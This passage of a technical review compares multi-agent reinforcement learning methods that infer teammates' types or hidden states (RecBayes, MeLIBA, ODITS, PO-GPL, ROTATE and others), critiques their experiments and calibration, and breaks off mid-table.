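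The printed loss also has a mistake. For each recording it is given as −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where p is the classifier's output, so the correct label doesn't appear in it. This is the entropy of the output, which is zero whenever the classifier is certain, even if it is wrong. A network that always named the greedy team with certainty would minimise it. The formula is the same in Ribeiro and colleagues' 2025 preprint and in the version published in 2026. The mistake is almost certainly only in the write-up, because the text calls the loss categorical cross-entropy and a network trained without labels could not have learned which output belongs to which team.

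### How well RecBayes worked

Ribeiro and colleagues tested RecBayes in 12 settings, covering foraging and predator-prey on 7×7 grids (117,649 states) and 10×10 grids (970,200 states). Each team followed a greedy strategy, a teammate-aware strategy, or one called probabilistic destinations, which plans how to encircle the target. The agent had to identify the team's strategy in one set of experiments and its task (which side each member should approach from) in another. In the third set, either could vary.

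Each agent played 16 trials with every team-task, and Ribeiro and colleagues repeated this for three separately trained copies of every agent that used neural networks. The total of 12,544 trials implies 14 team-tasks for each domain and grid size. Based on the averages, four of these appear to belong to the task experiments and three to the team experiments, with the combined experiments using the same seven again. In the larger predator-prey game, for example, the original team's combined average of 25.02 steps equals the four-to-three weighted average of its 12.11 and 42.23 steps in the separate experiments.

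The table shows the average number of steps to finish an episode. "Informed" agents use the same kind of learned policy as RecBayes but know the team-task from the start.

| Setting | Original team | Informed, PPO | RecBayes, PPO | Informed, DreamerV3 | RecBayes, DreamerV3 | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging 7 × 7, task | 6.9 | 7.6 | 13.0 | 8.1 | 15.4 | 223 |
| Foraging 7 × 7, team | 8.6 | 7.7 | 8.9 | 7.3 | 10.2 | 86 |
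| Foraging 7 × 7, both | 7.7 | 7.6 | 12.0 | 7.7 | 14.1 | 168 |
| Predator-prey 7 × 7, task | 9.6 | 11.2 | 21.4 | 9.8 | 17.3 | 271 |
| Predator-prey 7 × 7, team | 16.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 10.1 | 10.6 | 120 |
| Predator-prey 7 × 7, both | 12.6 | 10.7 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 15.7 | 209 |
| Foraging 10 × 10, task | 9.3 | 33.7 | 66.5 | 21.5 | 33.9 | 412 |
| Foraging 10 × 10, team | 11.5 | 15.7 | 19.3 | 15.2 | 25.9 | 230 |
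| Foraging 10 × 10, both | 10.3 | 26.7 | 37.4 | 18.8 | 35.5 | 339 |
| Predator-prey 10 × 10, task | 12.1 | 17.5 | 78.7 | 16.3 | 59.4 | 458 |
| Predator-prey 10 × 10, team | 42.2 | 31.8 | 32.7 | 20.2 | 18.8 | 271 |
| Predator-prey 10 × 10, both | 25.0 | 25.0 | 26.3 | 17.9 | 34.4 | 353 |

Ribeiro and colleagues convert these averages into scores, where 0 matches random moves and 1 matches the original team, and call any score above 0.90 near-optimal. RecBayes was near-optimal in 10 of 12 settings with PPO and in 11 with DreamerV3. Each exception was a task experiment on the ten-by-ten grid.

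By the end of the episodes, the classifier gave the correct team-task the highest probability in every combination tested. It recognised tasks sooner and more confidently than teams. Yet not knowing the task reduced performance more than not knowing the team, probably because two predators that head for the same side of the prey can't surround it, whereas the three strategies often lead to the same next move.

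### What the scores hide

The scale is very forgiving because an agent that moves at random performs so badly. In the task experiment on the larger predator-prey grid, RecBayes with PPO took 78.7 steps, more than six times the original team's 12.1, but it scores 0.85 because random moves took 458. An agent could have taken 57 steps, almost five times as many as the original team, and still have counted as near-optimal.

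Comparing RecBayes with the informed agents is more useful, since they differ only in whether the agent has to work out the team-task. RecBayes took 1.6 to 4.5 times as long as the informed agent when the task varied, and 0.9 to 1.7 times as long when only the team's strategy varied. RecBayes is therefore far better than random play and often quite close to the informed agent, but it still spends a lot of time working out the task.

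Some of the loss comes from weak policies, which better identification could not fix. In the larger foraging game with varying tasks, even the informed PPO agent needed 33.7 steps, compared with 9.3 for the teammate it replaced.

The gap between RecBayes and the informed agents tends to widen on the larger grid. Ribeiro and colleagues attribute this to classification being harder at scale. But the number of candidates stayed the same, so a likelier reason is that the agent's window covers only a quarter of the larger grid, compared with half of the smaller one.

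The averages are also noisy. The 78.7-step average has a standard deviation of 186, so a few episodes must have lasted hundreds of steps. If the combined experiment used the same seven team-tasks, its average should be about 59 steps, the weighted average of the separate results, or higher, since it has more candidates to tell apart. The reported average was only 26.3 steps. Differences of this size between training runs make a score of 0.85 or 0.99 in a single setting hard to interpret.

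RecBayes's experiments lack two comparisons. One is a control used in ATPO's experiments, which picks a library policy at random at every step. In RecBayes's predator-prey games with varying teams, the agent did almost as well as the informed agent, but without this control we can't tell whether the classifier was responsible.

The other missing comparison is with ATPO itself. Its planner would have been too slow, but the agent could have computed the exact posterior from sparse tables in the same episodes and recorded how far the classifier's probabilities were from it. This would have been easy on the smaller grid. The experiments show that the classifier usually ends up with the right answer, but they don't show how close its probabilities are to the exact ones along the way.

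### When the agent's own actions become evidence

There is a more basic reason to expect a difference. In ATPO's update, the probability of the agent's own action cancels because it is the same for every team-task. In RecBayes's training data it isn't. The recordings with the greedy team come from a policy adapted to the greedy team, and those with the teammate-aware team come from a different policy. What the classifier learns is therefore

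p̂(k | h) ∝ Nₖ × Π P(o | earlier history, a, k) × Π πₖ(a | earlier history),

and the last product doesn't cancel. Ribeiro and colleagues don't discuss this, and nobody has measured it in RecBayes, but it follows from how they collect the data.

In the hunt, the best response is to go north with the greedy team and south with the teammate-aware team. Suppose each learned policy makes the right choice with probability 0.9. The agent then goes north in 90% of the greedy recordings and 10% of the teammate-aware ones, so a perfectly trained classifier multiplies the odds of the greedy team by 9 whenever the agent goes north.

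Now the agent joins a teammate-aware team. It starts with even odds, so it goes north half the time. When it does, the classifier's probability for the greedy team jumps to 0.9, although the agent has learned nothing about its teammates. If the western predator then does not step east, the exact posterior for the greedy team is 0.2, but the classifier's is 0.69. The agent will probably go north again, which will raise the classifier's probability for the greedy team further.

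The agent's own actions push the probability of each team-task towards 0 or 1, but they don't favour any team, because the average change over the actions the agent might take is zero. If the observations revealed nothing, an agent that started with even odds on two teams would eventually become certain of one, and it would be wrong half the time.

Informative observations counteract this effect. In this example, each observed move shifts the log odds towards the true team by 0.83 on average. When the agent is convinced of the wrong team, its own actions shift them towards the wrong team by 1.76 per step. The two effects balance when the wrong team has a probability of about 0.74. Above that, the agent on average becomes increasingly confident in its mistake. A few misleading early observations can therefore be hard to recover from if the agent's policies for two teams differ more than the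 teams' observed behaviour does.

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this problem for agents that imitate an expert, and calls it self-delusion. In its simplest example, one of two boxes holds a prize, and an expert who knows which one always opens it. A model trained on recordings of the expert correctly learns that opening a box is always followed by a prize. When an agent uses the model to choose a box, it picks one at random and then predicts a prize with certainty, even though the box may be empty.

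They also tried a repeated version with five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The recorded expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time. An agent that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs of 20 rounds. When the agent left its own choices out of the update, it ended up on the best machine in all three runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but they match the prediction of the calculation above.

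The same problem exists in offline meta-reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from stored recordings to recognise which of many tasks it faces. *Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it the "behavior-policy shortcut", in which the network recognises the data-collection policy instead of the task. *Behavior-Invariant Task Representation Learning with Transformer-based World Models for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims to remove the shortcut through training, because representations that rely on it can fail on new tasks.

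Earlier ad hoc agents may also have had a version of it. POPP stores pairs of successive observations without the action in between. When it follows its policy for base, its own movements will tend to look like those in the base recordings. This could partly explain why it misidentified helios as base.

### How much this matters in RecBayes

RecBayes has some protection, perhaps by accident, because its recordings cover all of each policy's training, including the early episodes, when the agent moved more or less at random with every team. If half the recordings come from that period, one step north multiplies the odds of the greedy team by 0.7/0.3, or 2.3, instead of 9. Five steps north multiply them by about 20 instead of 59,000.

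In the example, this would be enough for the observations to outweigh the agent's mistake in the long run. Going north repeatedly is no longer nearly impossible under the teammate-aware team, since an untrained agent might have done it. An agent convinced of the wrong team would add at most about 0.37 per step to its mistake, while the observations would still subtract 0.83. This assumes that the classifier learns these proportions accurately, including for long histories that are rare in the data.

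Ortega and colleagues note that the effect is also small when the observations are informative enough. RecBayes usually found the right team-task, which suggests that the observations were mostly informative enough in its two domains. The risk is greatest when the agent's teammates are out of view, and when the policies for different team-tasks differ most, as they do when the task determines which side to approach from. RecBayes did worst in those settings, and a few episodes there lasted hundreds of steps. Slow identification could explain these results equally well, though. One could distinguish the two explanations by checking whether the classifier became confident of the wrong task in those episodes before any teammate came into view.

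### Recording data that avoids the problem

Leaving the agent's actions out of the classifier's input would not solve the problem, because the agent can infer its own movements from what it sees. If a wall was two cells away and is now one cell away, the agent has moved towards it.

In principle, the agent could divide the outputs by the policies' action probabilities, since it already runs every policy at each step and can keep a running product of πₖ(a | h) for each team-task. But these probabilities must come from the policy that made the recordings, and in RecBayes that policy kept changing.

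It is simpler to collect the data with a policy chosen independently of the team-task, for example by drawing one of the agent's trained policies at random before each practice episode. The agent's actions then carry no information about the label.

Kalanther, Bostwick and colleagues (2025), in *Evader-Agnostic Team-Based Pursuit Strategies in Partially-Observable Environments*, trained a classifier in this way for two drones that pursue a third through a simulated city. The evader follows one of two policies, and the pursuers have a trained response to each. For every training game, they chose both sides' policies at random. The classifier identified the evader's policy 98% of the time in training.

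Identification took much longer during real pursuits. Kalanther and colleagues attribute this to the pursuers switching policies partway through, which never happened in the training data. Identification still raised the success rate of pursuers that started with the wrong policy, from 3% to 28% against one evader and from 10% to 18% against the other. Pursuers that started with the right policy did no better or worse with identification against one evader, but their success rate fell from 60% to 45% against the other. RecBayes has the same mismatch between training and use, since its agent mixes policies at every step and its recordings contain only one policy at a time.

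Practising with the finished agent would deal with both problems. The agent would join each known team without being told which one it was and play with its current classifier and policies, and the recordings would be labelled with the correct team. Its actions would then depend only on its history, so their probabilities would cancel as they do in ATPO, and the recordings would include the switching. It would be better to train the new classifier on these recordings alone, because keeping the old ones would leave some of the bias.

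*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) supports this approach for agents built from models that predict actions. The paper proves that repeatedly retraining such a model on its own actions removes self-delusion, and reports that self-delusion shrank in experiments with simple games. A team classifier should be easier to repair than these models, because the agent knows the correct label for every practice episode.

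This extra practice would be a burden on human teammates, who would have to work with an agent that doesn't yet know how to help them. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that even RecBayes's ordinary training data would be difficult to collect from people, for reasons of practicality, privacy and consent. They add that success with people would also depend on trust and on how fluent the teamwork feels. *ReCoLLAB* also infers a teammate's type and plays the best response prepared for that type. People don't fall into a finite set of types, so an agent that works with them may have to do without a list of types.

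## Recurrent models of partners without a fixed list of types

RecBayes's classifier can only identify team-tasks it was trained on. An agent does not need a fixed list if it represents its teammate as a vector, a short row of numbers that a neural network computes from the history. The numbers have no preset meaning, and training adjusts the network until they help to predict the teammate's actions or to choose a good response. A teammate whose behaviour is halfway between greedy and teammate-aware can then have a vector halfway between the vectors for those two types.

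*Deep Interactive Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Meta-Learning* (Zintgraf, Devlin and colleagues, 2021) presents MeLIBA, an agent built on this idea. Like Hoang and Low's I-BRL, MeLIBA keeps a posterior over how its partner behaves and uses it to choose its actions. I-BRL needs an expert to write the formula for the partner's behaviour, whereas MeLIBA learns a model of that behaviour by practising with partners drawn at random from a population.

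### Character and mental state

MeLIBA describes each partner with two sets of numbers. The character m stays the same for the whole game, and the mental state mₜ can change at every step. A partner who always collects red coins needs only a character. A partner who cooperates after the agent has cooperated twice in a row also needs a mental state, because something has to keep the count. MeLIBA assumes that the partner's next action c depends on the present state and these two sets of numbers, and on nothing else in the history:

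P(c | history) = P(c | sₜ, m, mₜ).

The agent can't observe m or mₜ, so it keeps an approximate posterior, which is a bell curve for each number with a mean and a standard deviation. At the start of a game every mean is 0 and every standard deviation is 1. Each step then goes as follows:

1. A recurrent network, the encoder, takes in the latest state, all the agents' actions and the agent's own reward. It updates its memory and outputs new means and standard deviations.
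2. The policy network takes in the state, the means and the standard deviations, and outputs the probability of each action.

A third network, the decoder, exists only for training. It takes values of m and mₜ drawn from the bell curves and predicts what the partner will do in the rest of the game. It has a memory of its own, which carries the mental state forward. The recordings contain the partner's actual moves, so the training program can check the predictions. It adjusts the encoder and decoder to maximise the average of

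Σ log P(cₖ | sₖ, m, mₖ) − KL(new posterior ‖ previous posterior),

where the sum runs over the future steps k. The first term favours vectors that predict the partner well. The second penalises every change to the posterior, so that it moves only as far as the evidence justifies.

Suppose the encoder changes one normal distribution from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The KL divergence is log 2 + (0.5² + 1²)/2 − ½, or 0.82. Zintgraf and colleagues multiplied this term by 0.05, so the change improves the training objective if it raises the average log-probability of the partner's future moves by more than about 0.04. The formula that approximates Bayes' rule uses a weight of 1, so the lighter penalty probably makes the agent more certain about its partner than it should be.

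The policy trains separately, with PPO, on the reward for the whole game. This includes the early steps, when the agent doesn't yet know its partner, so the policy can learn to use a move to find out about the partner. The mixtures of best responses in RecBayes and ATPO can't do this.

Giving the policy the whole posterior matters for the same reason. Suppose the character of a greedy teammate is near −1 and that of a teammate-aware one is near +1. Before the agent has observed anything, a random draw from the posterior might be 0.9 on one step and −0.7 on the next, and a policy that received only the draw would head for the southern cell and then turn back. If the policy instead receives the posterior's mean of 0 and standard deviation of 1, it can learn a separate response to uncertainty.

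MeLIBA also avoids RecBayes's trouble with the agent's own actions, because a single policy plays with every partner.

### MeLIBA in two games

Zintgraf and colleagues first tried the game of chicken, in which two cars drive towards each other. If one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the first gets 8 points and the second gets nothing. If both swerve, they get 1 point each, and if neither does, they lose 1 point each. The agent played 13 rounds with one of three hand-coded partners, which swerve only if the agent has swerved in the last one, two or three rounds, depending on the partner.

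The best plan is to swerve until the partner first swerves, which reveals its type, and then to go straight whenever the partner is due to swerve again. If the partner starts by going straight, this plan earns 49, 33 and 25 points against the three types, while always swerving earns 12, 11 and 10.

MeLIBA learned the best plan using one number for the character and one for the mental state. The character separated the three partners within a step or two of their becoming distinguishable, and the mental state tracked the number of swerves. RL², a recurrent policy that learns from reward alone and has a memory of 128 numbers, also learned the plan. A version of MeLIBA without the mental state did worse because its decoder couldn't represent a partner that counts. LIOM, an earlier method that passes the policy a random draw from the posterior, did far worse than that version, and a larger vector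 narrowed the gap but didn't close it. LIOM differs from the version without a mental state mainly in the random draw, so this is fairly good evidence that the policy needs the whole posterior, at least when the vector is tiny.

The other game, Treasure Hunt, takes place on a ten-by-ten grid and lasts 100 steps. Two agents collect coloured coins and carry them to the bank of the same colour, earning 0.1 for each coin picked up and 1 for each correct delivery. Two of the three possible partners each collect a single colour, and the third alternates between colours. The agent does best by working out which colour its partner is after and collecting the others.

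| Agent | Average reward |
|---|---|
| MeLIBA, MeLIBA without mental state, LIOM | 10.0 to 10.2 |
| RL² | 7.7 |
| One policy for all partners, without memory | 1.3 |

Learning to predict the partner's actions clearly helped here, because RL² had the same information and earned a quarter less. But neither the mental state nor the whole posterior made any difference. Zintgraf and colleagues explain that a fixed character can encode the last coin the partner collected, which is enough to predict its next trip. MeLIBA's two innovations therefore improved results only in the game of chicken, which has two actions and no state.

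In both games, Zintgraf and colleagues trained and tested the MeLIBA agent with the same three partners, so a classifier with three outputs would have covered them all. The agent also observes the full state and all its partners' actions while it plays.

### Training with more information than the agent will have

A developer who trains an agent in simulation can record everything, even if the finished agent will observe only a small part of the environment. Three other methods use these recordings to train the vector, then have the agent compute it from its own observations.

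LIAM is the simplest of them. In *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2021) train an encoder that takes in only the agent's own observations and past actions, along with a decoder that reconstructs what the other agents observed and did. After training, the agent keeps the encoder, and its policy acts on the encoder's output vector. LIAM achieved significantly higher returns than baselines without this vector in cooperative, competitive and mixed environments.

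*Online Ad Hoc Teamwork under Partial Observability* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduces ODITS. During training, one encoder turns the full state and the teammates' actions into a vector, c, which has to help another network predict the team's long-run reward rather than anyone's actions. So c keeps the information that matters for the reward and can ignore other differences between teammates. A second encoder computes a stand-in, z, from the agent's last two observations, its last action and the last reward. Training makes z as informative about c as possible, and the finished agent uses z in place of c. In ODITS's predator-prey game, z is a single number. It sets the weights in the last layer of the network that chooses the agent's actions, so the same observation can lead to different moves with different teammates. That network is recurrent, but the encoder for z isn't.

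PO-GPL handles teams whose members come and go. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Rahman, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) starts from Bayes' rule over everything the agent can't see: which teammates are present, where they are, what they did last and what type each one is. Three versions of PO-GPL approximate the result. AE-GPL computes one vector per teammate with a recurrent autoencoder, VAE-GPL computes a normal distribution over such vectors, and PF-GPL keeps up to ten weighted particles. Graph neural networks, which apply the same small networks to every agent and every pair of agents, let each version handle any number of teammates. PO-GPL learns from its teammates' actions during training but doesn't need to see them afterwards.

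| Method | Seen in training | Seen in use |
|---|---|---|
| MeLIBA | Full state, partners' actions, own reward | The same |
| LIAM | Other agents' observations and actions, own observations and actions | Own observations and actions |
| ODITS | Full state, teammates' actions, own observations and actions, reward | Own observations and actions, reward |
| PO-GPL | Full state, actions of observed teammates, own observations and actions | Own observations and actions |

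ODITS needs a reward signal, which could be hard to get outside a simulator. For example, a robot that helps someone tidy a room gets no score after each step.

### Results with unfamiliar teammates

Gu and colleagues trained 60 candidate teams with five algorithms and picked 15 that behaved differently, eight for practice and seven for testing. They compared ODITS with three methods that choose among the eight practice types, one of them PLASTIC. ODITS did best in all six scenarios, three in predator-prey and three in a game about putting up buildings before they burn down. Replacing z with a fixed random vector lowered the score, so the agent was using z.

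The comparison isn't quite fair to the other methods, which were designed for an agent that sees the full state. Gu and colleagues gave them only the agent's limited view. In the building game, where one agent can finish a building alone, a single policy trained with all eight teams also beat the methods that use a fixed list of types.

A smaller game shows the problem with a fixed list of types. A teammate collects coins of two colours in a fixed order, and the agent must collect the same two colours, earning 100 for a right coin and losing 200 for a wrong one. In training, some teammates collect red and then green, and others collect green and then blue. The agent then meets a teammate that collects green and then red. If the agent uses a list of the two training types, it observes the teammate collecting green, infers correctly from that list that the teammate is the green-then-blue type,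 and starts collecting blue coins. ODITS learned to collect whichever colour its teammate was collecting at the time, which works for any pair of colours.

Rahman and colleagues also tested PO-GPL with teammates it had not met in training, in a foraging game, a hunting game called Wolfpack and a navigation game. In the navigation game, two agents must stand on two distant cells at the same time, and the agent loses points if it arrives without a teammate on the other cell. The table gives average returns over eight training runs. GPL-Q is a version that treats its window as the whole state, while DVRL and PPO learn without modelling teammates.

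| Method | Foraging | Wolfpack | Navigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE-GPL | 0.80 | 23.3 | 0.17 |
| AE-GPL | 0.76 | 23.8 | 0.24 |
| GPL-Q | 0.77 | 21.3 | 0.07 |
| PF-GPL, 10 particles | 0.61 | 18.1 | 0.02 |
| DVRL | 0.07 | 19.3 | −0.11 |
| PPO | 0.03 | 18.4 | −0.24 |

In foraging, DVRL and PPO did about as well as the other methods with familiar teammates but far worse with unfamiliar ones. Modelling teammates' actions therefore seems to be what helps an agent work with unfamiliar teammates. The evidence that reconstructing the hidden state helps is weaker, since the confidence intervals of VAE-GPL, AE-GPL and GPL-Q overlap in all three games.

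PF-GPL was the best at estimating how many teammates were present but the worst at predicting their actions, and across the methods, returns followed the accuracy of action predictions most closely. Its ten particles are also very few to represent a hidden state, several teammates and their types.

### The training population replaces the list

A vector can take any value, but the encoder has only learned to compute sensible values for teammates like those it trained with, so the model is limited by its training population instead of by a list of types. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that the diversity of the training teams considerably affected performance, and that nobody had yet measured how.

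Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *ROTATE*, make the population part of the learning problem. Their program alternates between two jobs. It trains a new teammate to expose the agent's weaknesses, then trains the agent with all the teammates produced so far. The score for a new teammate is based on the agent's regret:

regret = (return of the teammate with its best response) − (return of the teammate with the agent).

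If a cook who passes onions across a counter scores 100 with a partner trained for that habit and 60 with the agent, the regret is 40, so the agent can still learn to work better with that cook.

Training teammates only to maximize regret produces bad practice partners, because a teammate can raise regret by cooperating only in situations that its best response reaches and ruining the game everywhere else. ROTATE therefore also rewards the teammate for being able to do well with some partner from every situation it reaches. Wang and colleagues tested this in a five-step game with an action that ends the game with a penalty. Teammates trained on regret alone chose that action almost every time in over a third of the possible situations, while ROTATE's teammates almost never chose it.

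They then tested the agent in foraging and in five Overcooked kitchens, with 9 to 13 unfamiliar teammates in each. ROTATE had the highest average score in five of these six tasks. Another method, Fictitious Co-Play, did well mainly with teammates trained in the same kind of way as its own practice partners, and less well with hand-programmed ones. This is what one would expect if the population of practice partners limits performance.

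The practice partners shouldn't be too easy to work with, either. In one kitchen, the agent scored better in practice as Wang and colleagues gave more weight to cooperativeness, but it scored best with strangers at an intermediate weight. When they kept only the newest teammates for practice, the agent's scores fell in every task except the kitchen where each cook can work alone.

An agent still needs to identify its partner, whatever population it trains with. If two agents must each pick one of two objects at the same time and succeed only if they pick different ones, some teammates will always take the first object and others always the second. An agent with one move and no history cannot succeed reliably with both kinds of teammate.

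### ROTATE's belief model

ROTATE's training often replaces one player with another mid-episode to find out how well the teammate could have done from that point. This is easy when the players see the full state. If they see only part of the grid, each needs a memory, and a recurrent policy that takes over mid-episode has no hidden state of its own that encodes the earlier steps.

Wang and colleagues solved this with a shared belief model, a recurrent network that takes in partial observations and predicts the full state. It learned from recordings of teams that had trained together. The policies need no memory of their own because they all act on the output of the same network.

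They tested it in foraging on a seven-by-seven grid, where each agent saw two cells in every direction. The belief model located hidden food about 42% of the time and the teammate about 36% of the time, compared with 9% for random guessing. Using the belief model raised the average return from 0.75 to 0.89. CoMeDi, a rival way of generating teammates, reached 0.70 with recurrent policies.

A model that is wrong more than half the time can still be useful, since even a rough idea of where the food lies reduces searching. But the model also removed the handover problem during training, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. Its inference also differs from MeLIBA's, because the network estimates where things are, which corresponds to the belief state, and doesn't infer what kind of partner it has. It bases its guesses about an unseen teammate on how the recorded teams moved.

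### Language models and tabular foundation models

Partners that send messages give more evidence about their behaviour than partners that only move. ReCoLLAB uses language models to pick from known types, whereas *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) forecasts the decisions of individual AI agents without sorting them into types. The agents bargain over a sum of money or the price of an object, sending a written message with each offer. The predictor forecasts whether an agent will accept the current offer and, if not, what it will propose. Its inputs are the public state of the game, the dialogue and records of up to 16 earlier games by the same agent, but not the agent's prompt or code.

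Shapira and colleagues turn each decision in those records into a row of data, rather than using the more obvious method of giving the records to a large language model and asking what the agent will do next. The columns hold the round number, the offers so far, a numerical summary of the dialogue and the internal activations of a small language model that has processed the game. A tabular foundation model then predicts the missing decision. This is a neural network, usually a transformer like those used in language models, that can make predictions for a new table from labelled example rows without further training.

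In a tabular foundation model, each row of the table is a recorded example, and the network predicts new rows from similar ones. In a tabular model like ATPO's, by contrast, each row is a state and the rows share no information. Each row in the foundation model's table has a marker identifying the agent that made the decision. Rows from other agents act much like a prior, and rows from the agent's own earlier games are the evidence that updates it.

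The example rows came from more than 60,000 games between 13 leading language models. Shapira and colleagues tested their method on 91 agents students built at a hackathon. The agents ran on two small versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, with different prompts and control code. The method predicted their behaviour better than prompting a large language model directly. With 16 earlier games, adding the small model's activations improved the acceptance forecasts by about 4 points on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, and cut the error in predicted bargaining offers by 14%. The activations were much more useful than the small model's own answer to the same question.

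The tested agents were of a different kind from the example population, which makes this a harder test of generalisation than MeLIBA's three partners. But the method only forecasts decisions and doesn't choose any. An ad hoc agent that has just joined a team has no earlier games to look up, so at first it would have to rely on the rows from other agents.

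## How closely learned posteriors match exact ones

Ribeiro and colleagues call the network in *RecBayes* a Bayesian classifier. The name could be justified if the network identifies the right team-task, if its probabilities match those from Bayes' rule, or if the agent using it acts as well as any agent could with the same information. A network can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others, and the paper's experiments mainly test the first.

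### Right team, wrong probabilities

In the hunt, the greedy team has a posterior probability of 0.8 after the nearer western predator moves one step east. Suppose a trained network assigns it 0.99 instead. The greedy team is the more probable team under either posterior, and choosing it is right in 80 of every 100 hunts that begin this way. But the network is badly calibrated, because a calibrated network would be right 99 times out of 100 when it gave a probability of 0.99.

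The error matters when a wrong judgment loses many points. Suppose that heading north earns 10 points if the agent has judged its team correctly and loses 50 if it hasn't, while waiting a turn earns nothing. At the exact probability of 0.8, heading north is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the agent should wait. At the network's 0.99 it seems to be worth 9.4, so an agent that trusts the network goes north and loses 2 points per hunt on average.

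Calibration doesn't guarantee useful probabilities either. If the two teams are equally common, a network that always gives each team a probability of 0.5, whatever it observes, is perfectly calibrated. Comparing the network's output with the exact posterior after every step is a stricter test. In the example above, the KL divergence between the output and the exact posterior is 0.43.

Exact probabilities don't guarantee good actions. ATPO and RecBayes mix their best responses in proportion to the posterior, and neither best response in this example ever waits. With the exact probability of 0.8, the mixture loses 9.2 points per hunt on average, mostly because it goes south one time in five. It loses only 2.4 with the network's less accurate probability of 0.99, so an agent's score is poor evidence of calibration.

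Ribeiro and colleagues knew the true team-task in every trial, so they could have tested calibration without any tables. If a classifier's probabilities are exact, the average probability it gives to the correct team-task must equal the average of Σ p̂ₖ², the sum of its squared outputs. In the example, the squares of 0.99 and 0.01 add to 0.98, but the classifier gives the correct team an average probability of only 0.79.

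### What a fixed-size memory has to keep

A sufficient statistic is a summary of the history that gives the same predictions as the full history. If the agent sees the whole board and every move has the probabilities in the example, the sufficient statistic is the number of steps east minus the number of other moves. Ten steps east and seven other moves, in any order, give odds of 4³, or 64:1. With a larger library, the agent needs one running total per team-task, however long the episode lasts.

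When part of the board is hidden, an agent needs more than its current posterior over team-tasks to compute the next one. Suppose two histories both give the greedy team a probability of 0.8, but the missing predator is probably just outside the window in one and far away in the other. If the window stays empty on the next turn, that is evidence against the greedy team in the first case but only weak evidence in the second. RecBayes's small GRU can work without full belief states only if few features of those states affect what the agent will see later.

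A fixed-size memory eventually runs out of room if the details needed for prediction keep accumulating. For example, a teammate might walk for a while and then retrace its route. To predict the teammate's way back, the agent has to remember every step, which takes about 2.3 bits per step with five possible moves. Up to its maximum input length, a transformer avoids this limit because it keeps the whole history and can look up any part of it.

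This also allows a transformer to calculate a posterior from all the evidence at once. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) examined a language model trained to make Bayesian recommendations. The model's accuracy fell by 28% when information inside it could flow only as step-by-step updating requires, and by 16% when it could flow only as a single calculation at the end requires. The model therefore seems closer to the single calculation, without fully matching either method.

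### Recurrent networks against exact solutions

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang et al., 2020) compares recurrent networks with exact Bayesian agents on 14 small tasks. In one, the network predicts 20 flips of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After h heads and t tails, the exact probability that the next flip is heads is (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), which is the add-one rule for two outcomes. Four of the tasks are bandits, where the agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts.

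The networks were LSTMs, an older and slightly more complicated relative of the GRU, trained on millions of steps with a new coin or new slot machines in every episode. After training, their predictions were almost indistinguishable from the exact Bayesian ones, and in the bandit tasks they earned almost the same reward as the optimal strategy.

The networks' memories matched less well. Mikulik and colleagues trained one small network to translate an LSTM's memory into the exact agent's counts, and another to translate the counts into LSTM memory. The exact agent could reproduce the LSTM's outputs from the translated memory, but the LSTM couldn't always reproduce the exact agent's outputs from the translated counts. This is probably because the LSTM's memory holds all the information it needs but also distinguishes sequences that give the same evidence about the coin, such as heads-tails-heads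 and tails-heads-heads.

In these tasks, the hidden quantity never changes during an episode, whereas teammates keep moving. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested networks on a maze task in which the agent's position changes. The agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a corridor, and must remember this on the way there. With a corridor of length 50, distinguishing the 102 states takes log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The memories of the best networks contained about 6.5 bits of information about the exact belief state, and no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum reward.

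That maze tests memory more than probability, because an agent that remembers everything always knows exactly where it is. In a version where the agent moved in a random direction 30% of the time, the best policies still had at least 4.5 bits. When Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that didn't affect the reward, the networks kept less information about them as training went on. RecBayes depends on this kind of forgetting to keep its memory small.

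Finding information about the exact posterior in a network's memory doesn't show that the network uses it as a probability. Mikulik and colleagues found that even untrained LSTMs' states could be mapped fairly well to the exact agent's states in the bandit tasks, probably because a large random network ends up in a different state after each history. Lambrechts and colleagues found that the information increased during training, which makes their result more convincing.

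Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) show in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* that an agent can play near-optimally without a Bayes-like memory. They compared RL², which learns from reward alone, with an otherwise similar agent that also learned to predict its next observation and reward. Both earned close to the best possible return in most tasks, but the predicting agent's memory was much closer to the exact belief state.

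The difference in memory affected the reward in harder tasks. One task has ten slot machines, only one of them good, and an eleventh that pays little but whose payout reveals which one is good. RL² learned to try the eleventh machine first but then didn't use the information consistently, while the predicting agent found the best strategy. The same happened in a tiger problem where the tiger moves and the agent hears poorly.

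### A negative result for LSTMs

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, tested four kinds of network on problems with too many variations to memorise. In the first problem, the network must discover a secret pairing of 20 inputs with 20 outputs. After 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and the exact posterior gives each a probability of 0.25. In the second, it must track a hidden state that moves at random among five possibilities. Each sequence begins with new tables of transition and observation probabilities, which the network must use to do the same kind of belief update as ATPO. In the third, it must recall which target went with a given cue.

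The first two columns show the error in the network's uncertainty (the entropy of its prediction), in bits. The last column shows the share of correct answers.

| Network | Secret pairing | Moving hidden state | Recall |
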